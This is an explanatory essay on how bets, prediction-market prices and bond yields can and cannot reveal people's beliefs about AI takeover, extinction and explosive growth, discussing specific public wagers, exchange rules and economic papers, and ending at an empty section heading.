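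Ann, Ben and Cara all give the moratorium a 25% chance, but they would pay 29, 25 and 39 cents for the contract. Cara would pay most because she fears takeover most and expects it to ruin the dollar most completely. Suppose an observer read these prices as credences in the moratorium and applied Ann's chances of takeover, 5% with the moratorium and 25% without it, to all three. The observer would put Ann's credence in takeover at 19%, Ben's at 20% and Cara's at 17%, and would wrongly conclude that Cara was the least worried.

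It is hard to get the missing numbers from bets. Someone could offer Ann a contract on takeover that refunds her if the moratorium passes, but it would pay out after a takeover, when money would be worth less to her. She would therefore pay only 3.2 cents for it, although her real probability is 25%. Tsakas's proxy avoids this problem by using a side question with odds known in advance, but no researcher can arrange known odds for an act of Congress. It is easiest to ask Ann, before the linked event is settled, how much it would change her mind.

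In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano linked a bet on an earlier event to his beliefs about transformative AI. In 2021 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. They staked their credit as forecasters, and Christiano wrote down how a gold would change his other beliefs. His credence in transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his credence in a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. If there were no gold by 2025, his credence in transformative AI by 2040 should fall only slightly, to 23.7%, since 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% is about 25%.

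AI systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold standard at the IMO in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. But 40% was not necessarily Christiano's credence in 2025, since he had seen four years of other evidence by then. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier models already had much of what they needed for such problems, so the result was little news by the time of the contest.

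Yudkowsky and Christiano had also looked for an event that only Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but they found no clean disagreement that would "resolve before the end of days". Christiano was willing to bet that several years of rapid economic growth would come before the end of the world. He saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win this bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, so the contract would have to pay Yudkowsky just before the end, on somewhat arbitrary conditions. A linked event is useful for a bet only if the two sides disagree about it, and people with very different views of takeover may have the same expectations for the next few years.

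People may also disagree about what a settled bet implies. In 2022, researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would reach at most one of seven milestones, mostly scores on benchmarks, by 2026. Both had conceded by the end of 2023. One reader argued that Barnett should now expect extremely dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029, the view he had bet against. Barnett answered that his median date for AI that could score very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. But he said his date for AI that would radically transform human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047, because regulation or war could cause long delays between the two.

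### Feast or famine

Some bets get closer to the events themselves by settling on the state of the whole economy. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a bet with the co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if real gross world product in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums rise with consumer prices. Caplan judges the result, and he will count production that official statistics miss, such as AI systems building things in space for their own purposes. If either man dies before the bet is settled, nobody pays.

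At these odds Karnofsky breaks even at a credence of one in six if money is worth the same in every outcome, which is unlikely. Suppose the ordinary world grows by 3% a year and is 1.8 times as rich in 2044, each man's wealth keeps pace with world product, and utility is the logarithm of wealth.

| World | w | What 5,000 dollars are worth to either man, in ordinary dollars | Credence at which Karnofsky breaks even, if this is the only way he can win |
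|---|---|---|---|
| Feast: product four times the 2024 level | 0.45 | 2,300 | 31% |
| AI produces vast amounts for itself, and human life goes on as usual | 1 | 5,000 | 17% |
| Famine: product half the 2024 level | 3.6 | 18,000 | 5% |

Karnofsky said he was undecided between a dramatically good future and a dramatically bad one. If he thought feast and famine equally likely, he would break even at 9%. Losing the bet would hurt Caplan less in a feast, when he would be much wealthier, than in a famine, when he might be unable to pay.

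Accepting this bet therefore shows that Karnofsky takes extreme outcomes seriously, but it gives only a rough lower limit on how likely he thinks they are. It shows less about his views on AI takeover. A war could halve world product without AI being involved. A takeover that killed either man would cancel the payment, so Karnofsky's credence in extinction hardly affects his choice.

Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet of similar form in February 2026. *zeshen's Shortform* quotes the terms, under which deBoer wins if the US economy still looks normal three years later. The conditions include unemployment no higher than 18% and output between 30% below and 35% above its 2026 level. Thresholds this wide help to exclude ordinary shocks, since the pandemic pushed unemployment to nearly 15% in 2020. They also mean AI could transform much of the economy without deBoer losing.

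### Growth bets and the choice of currency

*Explosive Growth Bet*, on Caplan's blog Bet On It, describes a wager between Caplan and Barnett on whether real gross world product will exceed its previous peak by 30% in a single year before 2043. If it does, Caplan pays Barnett the value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 share index in July 2023. If not, Barnett pays Caplan the value of $500 invested the same way. Caplan chose shares because a fixed $2,000 would be trivial if Barnett were right.

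Whether betting in shares works depends on what the bettor owns. Suppose shares would be worth five times as much with explosive growth as without it, and utility is again logarithmic. A bettor whose own wealth also grew fivefold would value a prize in shares equally in both worlds, and would gain from the bet at any credence above 20%, the threshold implied by the odds. If the same person bet in inflation-adjusted dollars, the required credence would be 56%. Someone who owned no shares and got no richer would value the prize in shares five times as much after explosive growth, so a credence of 5% would be enough. An observer can more easily find out whether a person owns shares than what a dollar would be worth to her after a takeover.

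In August 2026, five people made a larger bet in inflation-adjusted dollars. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen put up 60,000 dollars against 240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises 15% above its previous peak within a year. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound from recession doesn't count, and only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers both sides sincere.

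The bet settles as soon as official figures show the growth, when Americans are on average only 15% richer. On the logarithmic assumption, w is then 0.87 and the fast-growth side breaks even at 22%, close to the implied probability of 20% stated in the terms. The break-even probability would be higher for a bettor who expected much more growth to follow or who already held shares that had soared. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his w depends on how much good a donation could do once growth had taken off. The bet is fairly good evidence about the start of abundance, but both sides could agree on its odds and still disagree completely about takeover.

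### Revenue, tasks and bets that assume the explosion

A person may accept a bet that looks bad in dollars if money would be worth more to them after the event they are betting on. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet of 5,000 dollars from a forum user called Remmelt against 25,000 from an experienced trader. Remmelt needed two of three things to happen: annual revenue below 1.6 billion dollars at OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, annual revenue below 400 million at Anthropic in either year, and a quarter by the end of 2026 in which Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell below 8.5 billion. The odds imply a chance of one in six. Remmelt wanted the money for organising communities against weakened AI companies, and if a dollar would do twice as much for that cause after a crash, he would break even at 9%. In the comments on the LessWrong copy, he lowered his estimate from a quarter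 to an eighth, which is too low to justify the bet in dollars but high enough to justify it as a hedge. He can no longer win, since OpenAI took in 13.1 billion dollars in 2025 and Anthropic has also passed its threshold. His loss is little evidence about takeover, because the trader had put the chance of a crash at only 4%, and people should hardly change their beliefs when something so unlikely does not happen.

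In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do eight of ten tasks, from following the plot of a film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If it can, Marcus gives 2,000 dollars to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if it can't, Brundage gives 20,000 dollars to a charity that Marcus chooses. Taken at face value, these stakes suggest that Brundage is more than 91% confident that it will. But each man has promised to donate his own stake even if he wins, so the result won't make either of them richer or poorer, and the odds depend partly on how much they care which charity gets the money. Marcus and Brundage tell readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

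The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself from 2027, invited sceptics to bet. One of them, Diego Basch, bet the group 100 dollars at even odds that AI would not reach the group's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. In *AI 2027*, a post on reactions to the scenario, the group complains that most offers depend on whether there will be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, and asks for conditional bets on what will happen if there is one.

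A conditional bet can instead cancel out the change in what money is worth. If both sides get their stakes back unless the explosion happens, they can win or lose only in worlds after the explosion. If a dollar is worth a tenth as much in all those worlds, the tenth cancels out, as it does in each report under Tsakas's method, and the price equals the person's credence in the outcome given an explosion. Hanson and Fox made a bet of this kind, for whatever 3,000 dollars in S&P 500 funds had become, on whether the first AI to dominate humans would derive from emulations of human brains. They bet at even odds, which suggests that Hanson thought the chance of emulations coming first was at least half, and that Fox thought it was at most half. The bet doesn't show how likely either of them thought it was that AI would dominate humans at all.

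## The case for long-dated market contracts with better terms

Caplan waited nine years for a second pessimist to accept his terms. On a prediction exchange, people don't have to search for someone to bet against. Strangers trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens, the exchange holds the stakes, and anyone can read the latest price. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best-known exchanges that take real money, and Manifold is a similar site that uses play money. Manifold tells new users that a price converges on the truth as more people trade. An exchange also decides whether stakes earn interest, who judges the result and what winners receive, so it could in principle remove distortions that private bettors have to accept.

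### How a 3% belief can leave a 20-cent price

An exchange creates its contracts in pairs. When one trader offers 20 cents for a "Yes" and another offers 80 cents for a "No", the exchange takes the dollar, gives each a contract, and later pays the dollar to whoever was right. Anyone who wants to bet against an event must therefore buy a No and leave the money with the exchange, often until the deadline.

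Suppose the event is an AI takeover within five years, every trader's credence in it is 3%, and a dollar keeps its worth whatever happens. A No then has a 97% chance of paying 1 dollar. A trader who could earn 4% a year on savings would pay at most

0.97 / 1.04⁵ = 0.797

or about 80 cents for it, so nobody gains by pushing the Yes below 20 cents. A Yes is worth only 0.03 / 1.04⁵ to the same trader, or 2.5 cents, so nobody gains by buying one above that price either. Between 2.5 and 20 cents, all these traders do best to stay out. If a few enthusiasts bid the Yes up to 20 cents, it can stay there for years although hardly anyone thinks the event that likely.

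The correction for impatience that works for a single buyer makes the estimate worse here. Dividing Ann's price by the price of a safe bond removes the effect of waiting because she is buying a Yes. Dividing a market price of 20 cents by a bond price of 82 cents gives 24%, which is even further from 3%. Dividing the No price by the bond price gives the right answer, 97% for No. But an observer who sees only the market price can't tell whether impatient buyers of Yes are holding it down or impatient buyers of No are leaving it too high.

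Zero Expectation's *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* shows that the cost of waiting pulls prices towards the middle, making unlikely events look likelier than they are and near-certain ones look less certain. Its example is a 3% price on Jesus returning in 2026. Private bets can avoid this. Two friends who bet 1,000 dollars can keep their money invested until one pays the other, but only because they trust each other.

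### Interest, loans and points

The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the stakes. Kalshi started at 4.05% a year on both cash and open contracts. By 4 December 2026 it was paying 3.50%, only to customers in the United States with an average balance of at least 250 dollars, and it can change the rate at any time. Polymarket was paying 4% in March 2026, but only on thirteen listed events, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine, so a trader who bet against an AI event there earned no interest.

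The next table shows how high the Yes could stay in the five-year example, assuming a steady price and no fees.

| Yearly interest on open contracts | If doubters could earn 4% elsewhere | If doubters could earn 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 cents | 40 cents |
| 3.5% | 6 cents | 31 cents |
| 4% | 3 cents | 29 cents |

Interest at the savings rate corrects the price if the doubters would otherwise keep their money in savings. It does much less if they expect to earn more from shares or other bets. Zero Expectation suggests that Manifold could pay perhaps 30% interest to traders with small accounts and 3% to those with very large ones, because people with little capital give up more by locking it away. Only a site that issues its own currency could afford such rates.

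There is some evidence that interest matters. Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket’s Long-Term Problem*, a trader's blog post, compares contracts on whether the Seattle Seahawks would win the next Super Bowl. They cost 8.5 cents on Kalshi and 10.5 cents on Polymarket, which paid no interest on them, and Kalshi's trading volume was usually 25 to 30 times larger. Forgoing 4% interest for nine months costs about 3 cents on the dollar, so no one could profit by correcting the 2-cent gap. On Polymarket, about 30,000 dollars would have bought every No on offer. In contrast, it took about 600,000 dollars to move the price of a JD Vance victory in the 2028 election, which did earn interest there, by a tenth of a percentage point. Elections also attract more money than football on Polymarket for other reasons, so the size of this difference between the two contracts proves little.

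Manifold lends traders part of their stakes back. Zero Expectation tests this on a coin toss that settles in a week, with 100 units of play money at stake and a trader who values money 1% less for each day of delay. The fair bet is worth −6.8 units to the trader with no loan or interest, −6.6 with a daily loan of 1%, and −0.07 with daily interest of 1%. A loan would eliminate the loss from delay only if it returned the whole stake immediately.

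Manifold briefly paid 5% interest on positions. According to its *New financial system* (2026), users were creating fake markets to collect the interest, and the return of free daily loans had made it less necessary. In April 2026 Manifold capped ordinary users' total loans at the value of their holdings minus what they owed. Traders complained in the comments that such a cap steers people towards markets that settle soon, because a long bet uses up borrowing capacity for years. Subscribers can borrow more at 0.03% a day, which compounds to 11.6% a year and would leave no profit on most five-year bets.

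Metaculus, a forecasting site, requires no stake, so its forecasters avoid the cost of locking up money while they wait. They earn points and compete for medals, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the points follow a logarithmic rule, which is proper. But points, like dollars, can be worth more in one state than in another. If Ann cared only about her score, and cared a tenth as much about it after a takeover, she would report 2.4%.

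The same limit applies to interest. Suppose an exchange pays the full 4%, so that waiting costs nothing. Half the traders are like Ann, who gives takeover a 20% chance and would pay 2.4 cents for a Yes. The other half give it 3% and expect a dollar to keep its worth, so they would pay 3 cents. At a price of 2.7 cents, the second group buys Yes and Ann's group buys No, even though Ann's group thinks takeover is more likely. The price then implies a lower probability than any trader believes.

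### What the AI contracts actually say

Few long-dated contracts are about takeover itself. The busiest are about whether a company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* relays one of Kalshi's markets to users of a crypto wallet, and ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* tracks Polymarket's version. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* is closer to a contract on catastrophe.

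| Event | Exchange | Price of Yes | Date of price | What must happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI achieves AGI before 2027 | Kalshi | 15% | April 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI |
| The same, before 2028 | Kalshi | 26% | April 2026 | The same |
| The same, before 2030 | Kalshi | 44% | April 2026 | The same, by 31 December 2029 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 12% | June 2026 | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI |
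| AI kills more than 5% of humans before 2030 | Manifold | 5% | March 2025 | The deaths occur in less than three months |

The cost of waiting is enough on its own to make the 44% consistent with a wide range of beliefs. If all traders on Kalshi agreed about the probability, received 3.5% interest and could earn 4% elsewhere, their credence would be between 43% and 45%. If they could earn 10% elsewhere, it could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

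These prices also depend on what OpenAI says, because under Kalshi's rule only an announcement of AGI counts. OpenAI could build AGI and say nothing, or announce it early for commercial reasons. But an announcement would not in itself change what a dollar is worth, so w is close to 1 and the price distorts traders' beliefs about the announcement far less than the price of a takeover contract would.

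Contracts that settle soon draw far more money than long-dated ones. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly 10 million dollars in one week. By contrast, only seven people had traded in Manifold's market on mass deaths. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which asks whether AI will cut the human population below 5,000 before 2100 under various conditions, had two traders in May 2026, so its prices reflected only those two people's opinions. One price was 66%, for the case in which an AI catastrophe strikes before 2050 and the response is insufficient.

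### Who settles the contract after a takeover?

Each exchange relies on someone being there to declare the result. For Kalshi's AGI contract, that is OpenAI. If an AI took control of the company before any announcement, or the company ceased to exist, the contract would resolve to No under its wording, and traders who bet Yes because they correctly expected a catastrophe would lose. Even in ordinary times, the rule favors people who know what the company will say. Drew writes that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

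On Polymarket, approved proposers submit a result, and if somebody disputes it, holders of a crypto token can vote through a system called UMA. ClearMarket gives the AGI contract a low grade for clarity because the contract accepts several sources and has no rule for when they disagree. After a takeover, settling a dispute would require token holders who were alive, online and free to vote as they saw fit. On Manifold, the person who created a market decides the result, and moderators step in only in exceptional circumstances. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists a Manifold market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would settle the site's markets correctly.

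If nobody can settle a contract, neither side gets paid, so that outcome doesn't affect the price. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on the mass-death market. He wrote that in most cases where AI kills more than 5% of humanity, it kills everyone, so the market concerns the narrower case in which about half a billion people die and Manifold keeps working. A trader might think AI has a 24% chance of killing more than 5% of humanity before 2030, and that five in six of those cases would leave no one alive. The market would then settle Yes in 4% of cases and No in 76%, so the trader's price would be 4 / 80, or 5%, which was the market price in March 2025. A trader who thought extinction impossible would offer the same price if they put the chance of AI killing more than 5% of humanity at only 5%.

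The price means even less when the event is extinction. A reader of Kendiukhov's list called such markets "mana-weighted polls" (mana is Manifold's currency) because people who hold Yes can never benefit. Scrooge McDuck makes the same point in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* and adds that doubters have little reason to bet either, since they can earn more in markets that settle sooner. Neither side has much interest in the payout, so people trade mostly to express a view.

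A Manifold user designed a market to address this problem. In 2100, the creator or a successor will ask experts what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. The market settles only if humanity survives to hold the poll, so Yes and No holders are paid in the same worlds. The average change in the worth of money therefore cancels out, as it does in a conditional bet.

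However, the worlds in which humanity survives would be a biased sample. Suppose Ann thinks it equally likely that the true danger was 38% or 2%, which averages 20%, and that the experts will know which it was. Humanity survives 62% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so surviving worlds are more often the safe ones, and the experts' answer averages about 16%. The money would also be locked up until 2100, and at 4% a year, a dollar then is worth about 5 cents in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* points out that the winners of bets a century away will probably be dead. Bettors could sell the contract earlier, but only to someone who expected to resell it or collect on it.

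### Paying in something other than dollars

Even a market that pays interest and settles correctly pays Ann in dollars, which she expects to lose nine-tenths of their value. The exchange could pay in something else, such as shares, which Caplan and Barnett used in their private bet. A much larger market has paid in something other than dollars for years.

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's default, for which the buyer pays a yearly premium. Swaps on US government debt commonly pay out in euros. A US default would probably weaken the dollar, and buyers do not want to be compensated in a weakened currency.

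The premiums in two currencies together imply how a default would change the exchange rate, but not how much purchasing power either currency would lose. In an invented example, insurance against a default costs 0.50% a year if it pays in euros and 0.40% if it pays the same sum, at today's exchange rate, in dollars. The dollar version is worth four-fifths as much, so traders are acting as if a default would cut the dollar by a fifth against the euro. But the ratio would be the same if default halved what a euro could buy and cut what a dollar could buy by 60%, because 0.4 / 0.5 is also four-fifths.

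Ann's bets work the same way. Dividing her betting odds in rice by her betting odds in dollars cancels out her credence and leaves only the worth of rice relative to the dollar after takeover. Her prices of 2.4% in dollars and 56% in rice imply that takeover would make rice fifty times more valuable relative to the dollar, and Ben and Cara can agree with both prices.

| Person | Credence in takeover | Worth of a dollar after takeover | Worth of rice after takeover | Price in dollars | Price in rice |
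|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | 0.1 | 5 | 2.4% | 56% |
| Ben | 2.4% | 1 | 50 | 2.4% | 56% |
| Cara | 50% | 0.025 | 1.25 | 2.4% | 56% |

A third unit would add another ratio but leave the credences hidden, as Dana's bets in dollars and yen did. A second price helps only when an outside observer can judge what one of the units would be worth to the person. An observer who was confident that rice would be worth five times as much to Ann if the event happened could work out her credence, and then what a dollar would be worth to her. Choosing the unit therefore moves the guesswork to whichever good is easiest to judge.

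James Medlock, a pseudonymous writer, offered to bet anyone a million dollars that the United States would not enter hyperinflation. In March 2023 Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, accepted and staked a million dollars against one bitcoin, then worth about $26,000, for 90 days. Srinivasan would win if the price of a bitcoin rose above a million dollars. The bet solved the problem of being paid in a ruined currency, because he would have won a bitcoin if dollars had become nearly worthless.

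The odds still don't show what Srinivasan believed, because his break-even credence in hyperinflation depends on what a bitcoin would buy afterwards. It is 97% if a bitcoin kept the buying power it had in March 2023, 79% if that buying power rose tenfold, and 50% if one bitcoin came to buy what a million dollars had bought. He could also have spent his million on 38 bitcoins, which would have paid him far better had he been right. He conceded in early May and paid out 1.5 million dollars, divided equally between Medlock, a charity and bitcoin developers. He described the money as the price of a public warning about the banking system, so like Colbourn he was partly paying for attention.

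Computing power looks like a more natural unit for bets about AI, and exchanges already offer contracts on its price. In August 2026, Kalshi had contracts on the rental cost of five types of chip. On 6 August, a bet that renting Nvidia's H200 chip would average more than 5 dollars an hour that month cost 30 cents (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi’s CEO is racing to build a futures market*). The large futures market operators CME Group and Intercontinental Exchange have announced products of their own. Kalshi's contracts pay in dollars, so they help a company worried about expensive chips but not someone worried that money will become worthless.

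A contract could instead pay in chip-hours, but their value after the event would be hard to predict. Someone with a credence of 20% in abundance, who would value a dollar a fifth as much if abundance came, would pay 4.8 cents for a contract that pays a dollar in that case. If abundance made a chip-hour five times as expensive, she would pay 20% of a chip-hour for the chip-hour version, and her price would equal her credence. If newer chips cut the price of an H200 chip-hour to a tenth, she would pay 0.5%. Roberts notes that rental prices can swing by as much as 137% within a year, and that new chips raise efficiency by unpredictable amounts. Markets also need an agreed standard. Oil traders took years to settle on theirs, and a planned futures market in California almonds failed partly for lack of one.

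Land doesn't become obsolete, but plots differ even more than almonds do, and an exchange could not easily hold them as stakes. It could instead pay the dollar value of an acre, which would protect the winner against inflation. But this wouldn't help if dollars stopped buying things, or if the winner no longer had a secure claim to any property.

Shares are the most practical alternative, because an exchange could hold both sides' stakes in an index fund. This would also remove most of the cost of waiting. In the five-year example, the doubters who expected to earn 10% in shares would expect the same return on their stakes, so the highest Yes price they would not bet against would fall from 31 cents to about 3 cents. But an observer would still need to know what shares each trader owned, as with Caplan and Barnett's bet.

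## The case for reading beliefs from interest rates and share prices

A prediction exchange has to write a contract on AI takeover and find people to trade it, but governments already sell bonds that repay a fixed amount of purchasing power in thirty years, and investors trade them every day. A buyer gives up money now for money in a world that AI may have transformed or left without people. The price she will pay therefore depends on how likely she thinks those worlds are and what she expects money to be worth in them.

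Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that these beliefs should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have little reason to save if they expect to be rich later, and no reason if they expect to be dead. If investors came to expect either abundance or extinction, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

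### The interest-rate formula

A standard model of saving gives the rate at which people are content neither to save more nor to save less:

r = ρ + γ × g + δ − ½ × γ² × V

Here r is the real interest rate. Impatience, ρ, is how much less people value something merely because it comes a year later. The growth rate of consumption is g, and γ is people's aversion to uneven consumption, which measures how fast an extra dollar loses its worth as they get richer. With γ at 1, which is Bernoulli's logarithmic assumption, someone whose consumption grows by 2% finds an extra dollar worth about 2% less next year, so she wants 2% more interest before she will wait for it. The yearly risk of extinction is δ. A lender who thinks there is a 3% chance that nobody will be alive to collect wants about 3% more from the worlds in which somebody is. (Chow and colleagues fold this term into impatience, since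 both make the future count for less.)

The last term accounts for uncertainty, where V is the variance of growth. A bad year raises the value of an extra dollar by more than an equally surprising good year lowers it, so people who are unsure about the future save as a precaution, which lowers interest rates.

| Expectation | Impatience | Aversion × growth | Extinction risk | Uncertainty | Real interest rate |
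|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2% | 1% | 1 × 2% | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Growth of 30% | 1% | 1 × 30% | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| Growth of 2%, extinction risk of 3% a year | 1% | 1 × 2% | 3% | 0 | 6% |
| Growth of 2%, give or take 10 points | 1% | 1 × 2% | 0 | −0.5% | 2.5% |

In the paper, transformative AI that goes well means growth of 30% a year. The uncertainty term is small in the table because γ is 1. With a γ of 3, the same uncertainty would lower the rate by 4.5 percentage points.

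The formula is closely related to the price formula for bets. A safe bond pays in every state, so its price is the sum of credence times w over all the states, reduced for impatience. In the earlier example of someone who gave abundance 20%, takeover with survivors 10% and extinction 10%, that sum was 0.65. If she were perfectly patient, and no richer in the ordinary state than she is today, she would pay 65 cents for a bond that repays a dollar in ten years, a yield of 4.4% a year. The formula for bets divides by this sum, which cancels out extinction, but extinction still affects the price of a bond because the buyer pays now, as the doubter does in a prepaid bet.

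But someone who gives extinction a 35% chance and expects the world to be ordinary otherwise would also pay 65 cents for the bond. The bond's price reflects how much people expect the value of money to fall on average, but not whether they expect it to fall because they will be rich or because they will be dead.

### When growth does not make a dollar matter less

The argument about extinction holds in every model that Chow and colleagues consider. The argument about abundance depends on people valuing an extra dollar less as they get richer, which might not happen. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also brings better goods and new ones. If prices stayed the same while quality rose sharply, a dollar would buy more enjoyment later than now, and people would want to save more. Falling interest rates could then be a sign of AGI.

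Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If new goods arrived fast enough to keep an extra dollar as useful as ever, expected abundance would leave rates unchanged, although expected extinction would still raise them. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, because equal growth for everyone would make nobody feel richer. In some models, growth and rates also move in opposite directions. In one by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

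To test the ordinary case, Chow and colleagues measured ten-year real interest rates using yields on inflation-linked bonds in 14 countries and, for a wider group of 89, ordinary yields minus professional inflation forecasts. They compared changes in these rates with changes in growth forecasts. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.53 points on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1. Expected growth never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in real-rate changes. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) describes a June 2026 revision in which real rates still rise with both expected and actual growth. Earlier studies had mostly found a weak or negative relationship.

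Taken literally, 0.53 means that a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 percentage points to real interest rates. This is a long extrapolation, because no country in the data has expected growth anywhere near that high, but even a third of the effect would be easy to see.

### What today's rates rule out

In an interview recorded on 31 March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), Halperin put the thirty-year real interest rate in the United States at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concluded that markets do not strongly expect 30% growth in the next few decades. The forum post from which the paper grew, written when rates were lower, drew a more careful conclusion. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued there that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to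 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it.

A third possibility is that investors take these outcomes seriously but are far from sure of them. The 31% in the formula assumes that everyone is certain of explosive growth. Investors might instead assign some probability to doom or abundance before the bond matures, and otherwise expect an ordinary world. Then, even if money became worthless in the extreme case, the bond's price would fall only by a fraction equal to that probability, and the loss would be spread over all the years until it matures.

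| Credence in doom or abundance before the bond matures | Most it can add to a ten-year rate | Most it can add to a thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 26 points | 8 points |

If every investor shared Ann's credence of 20% and applied it to the next thirty years, the thirty-year rate would be at most 0.7 points higher than otherwise, and nobody can estimate that baseline to within 0.7 points. Halperin said that long-term rates had risen by three or four points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because central banks were fighting inflation, and that even growth of 5% would be hard to detect in those rates. The level of rates is therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of doom or abundance soon, but only weak evidence that they don't put the chance at 20%.

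The table also shows that a bond's price depends little on which extreme investors have in mind. At the w of 0.02 used earlier, the prospect of abundance lowers the price almost as much as the prospect of extinction.

### Bond yields around the release of new models

Studying changes in yields avoids the need to know their normal level. If investors care about transformative AI, news about it should move yields. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with the release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

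Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around model releases, by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after a release. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell. The decline usually began two or three weeks before a release, perhaps because outside experts had already tried some of the models.

Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi estimated how often a fall of this size would happen by chance. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured yields around those. In the other they kept the real dates but shifted the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days. They also split the releases into 17 around which the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier and 13 around which it moved later. The table gives the probabilities of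 a movement this large if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that brought forecasts forward | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
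| 13 that pushed forecasts back | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The evidence is fairly strong for the shorter window and for the releases that impressed forecasters, and much weaker elsewhere. The fall did not depend on any single release. Dropping two or three did not change its direction, though for some combinations it was no longer statistically significant.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this result. An earlier version of the paper found the same fall, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced it with the single word "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do seem to take transformative AI seriously. The conclusions answer different questions. Bonds unrelated to AI companies would hardly move around model releases if investors thought AI was just another product. But the formula predicts that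 yields rise when investors become more confident of explosive growth or extinction, whereas they actually fell.

Andrews and Farboodi put numbers on this using a version of the formula with a γ of 2. The average release would have lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning a disaster or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly chance. The second figure is very hard to believe, because investors would need to have started with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about a 59% chance of an extreme outcome within thirty years, and then lost that belief during three years in which AI advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Andrews and Farboodi also find the sizes surprising and treat the model's assumptions as implausible.

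Comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones is a more direct way to check whether beliefs about extinction explain the fall. Suppose that nobody values money after extinction or in a world without scarcity, so that w is zero in both. A rise in the chance of either would then cut the prices of both kinds of bond by the same proportion, leaving the ratio of the two prices unchanged. The same cancellation makes a conditional bet work. But the ratio changed around the releases for bonds that mature in nine years or more, so a change in the chance of a worthless dollar can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary bonds gained more, which suggests that investors also came to expect less inflation.

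Other economists have proposed explanations in which AI news is good news for growth. The gains may go to rich households that save most of them, pushing rates down. Or growth may improve the US government's finances, making its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the second idea, because the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. They do not think their data can settle the matter.

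### Open and closed models

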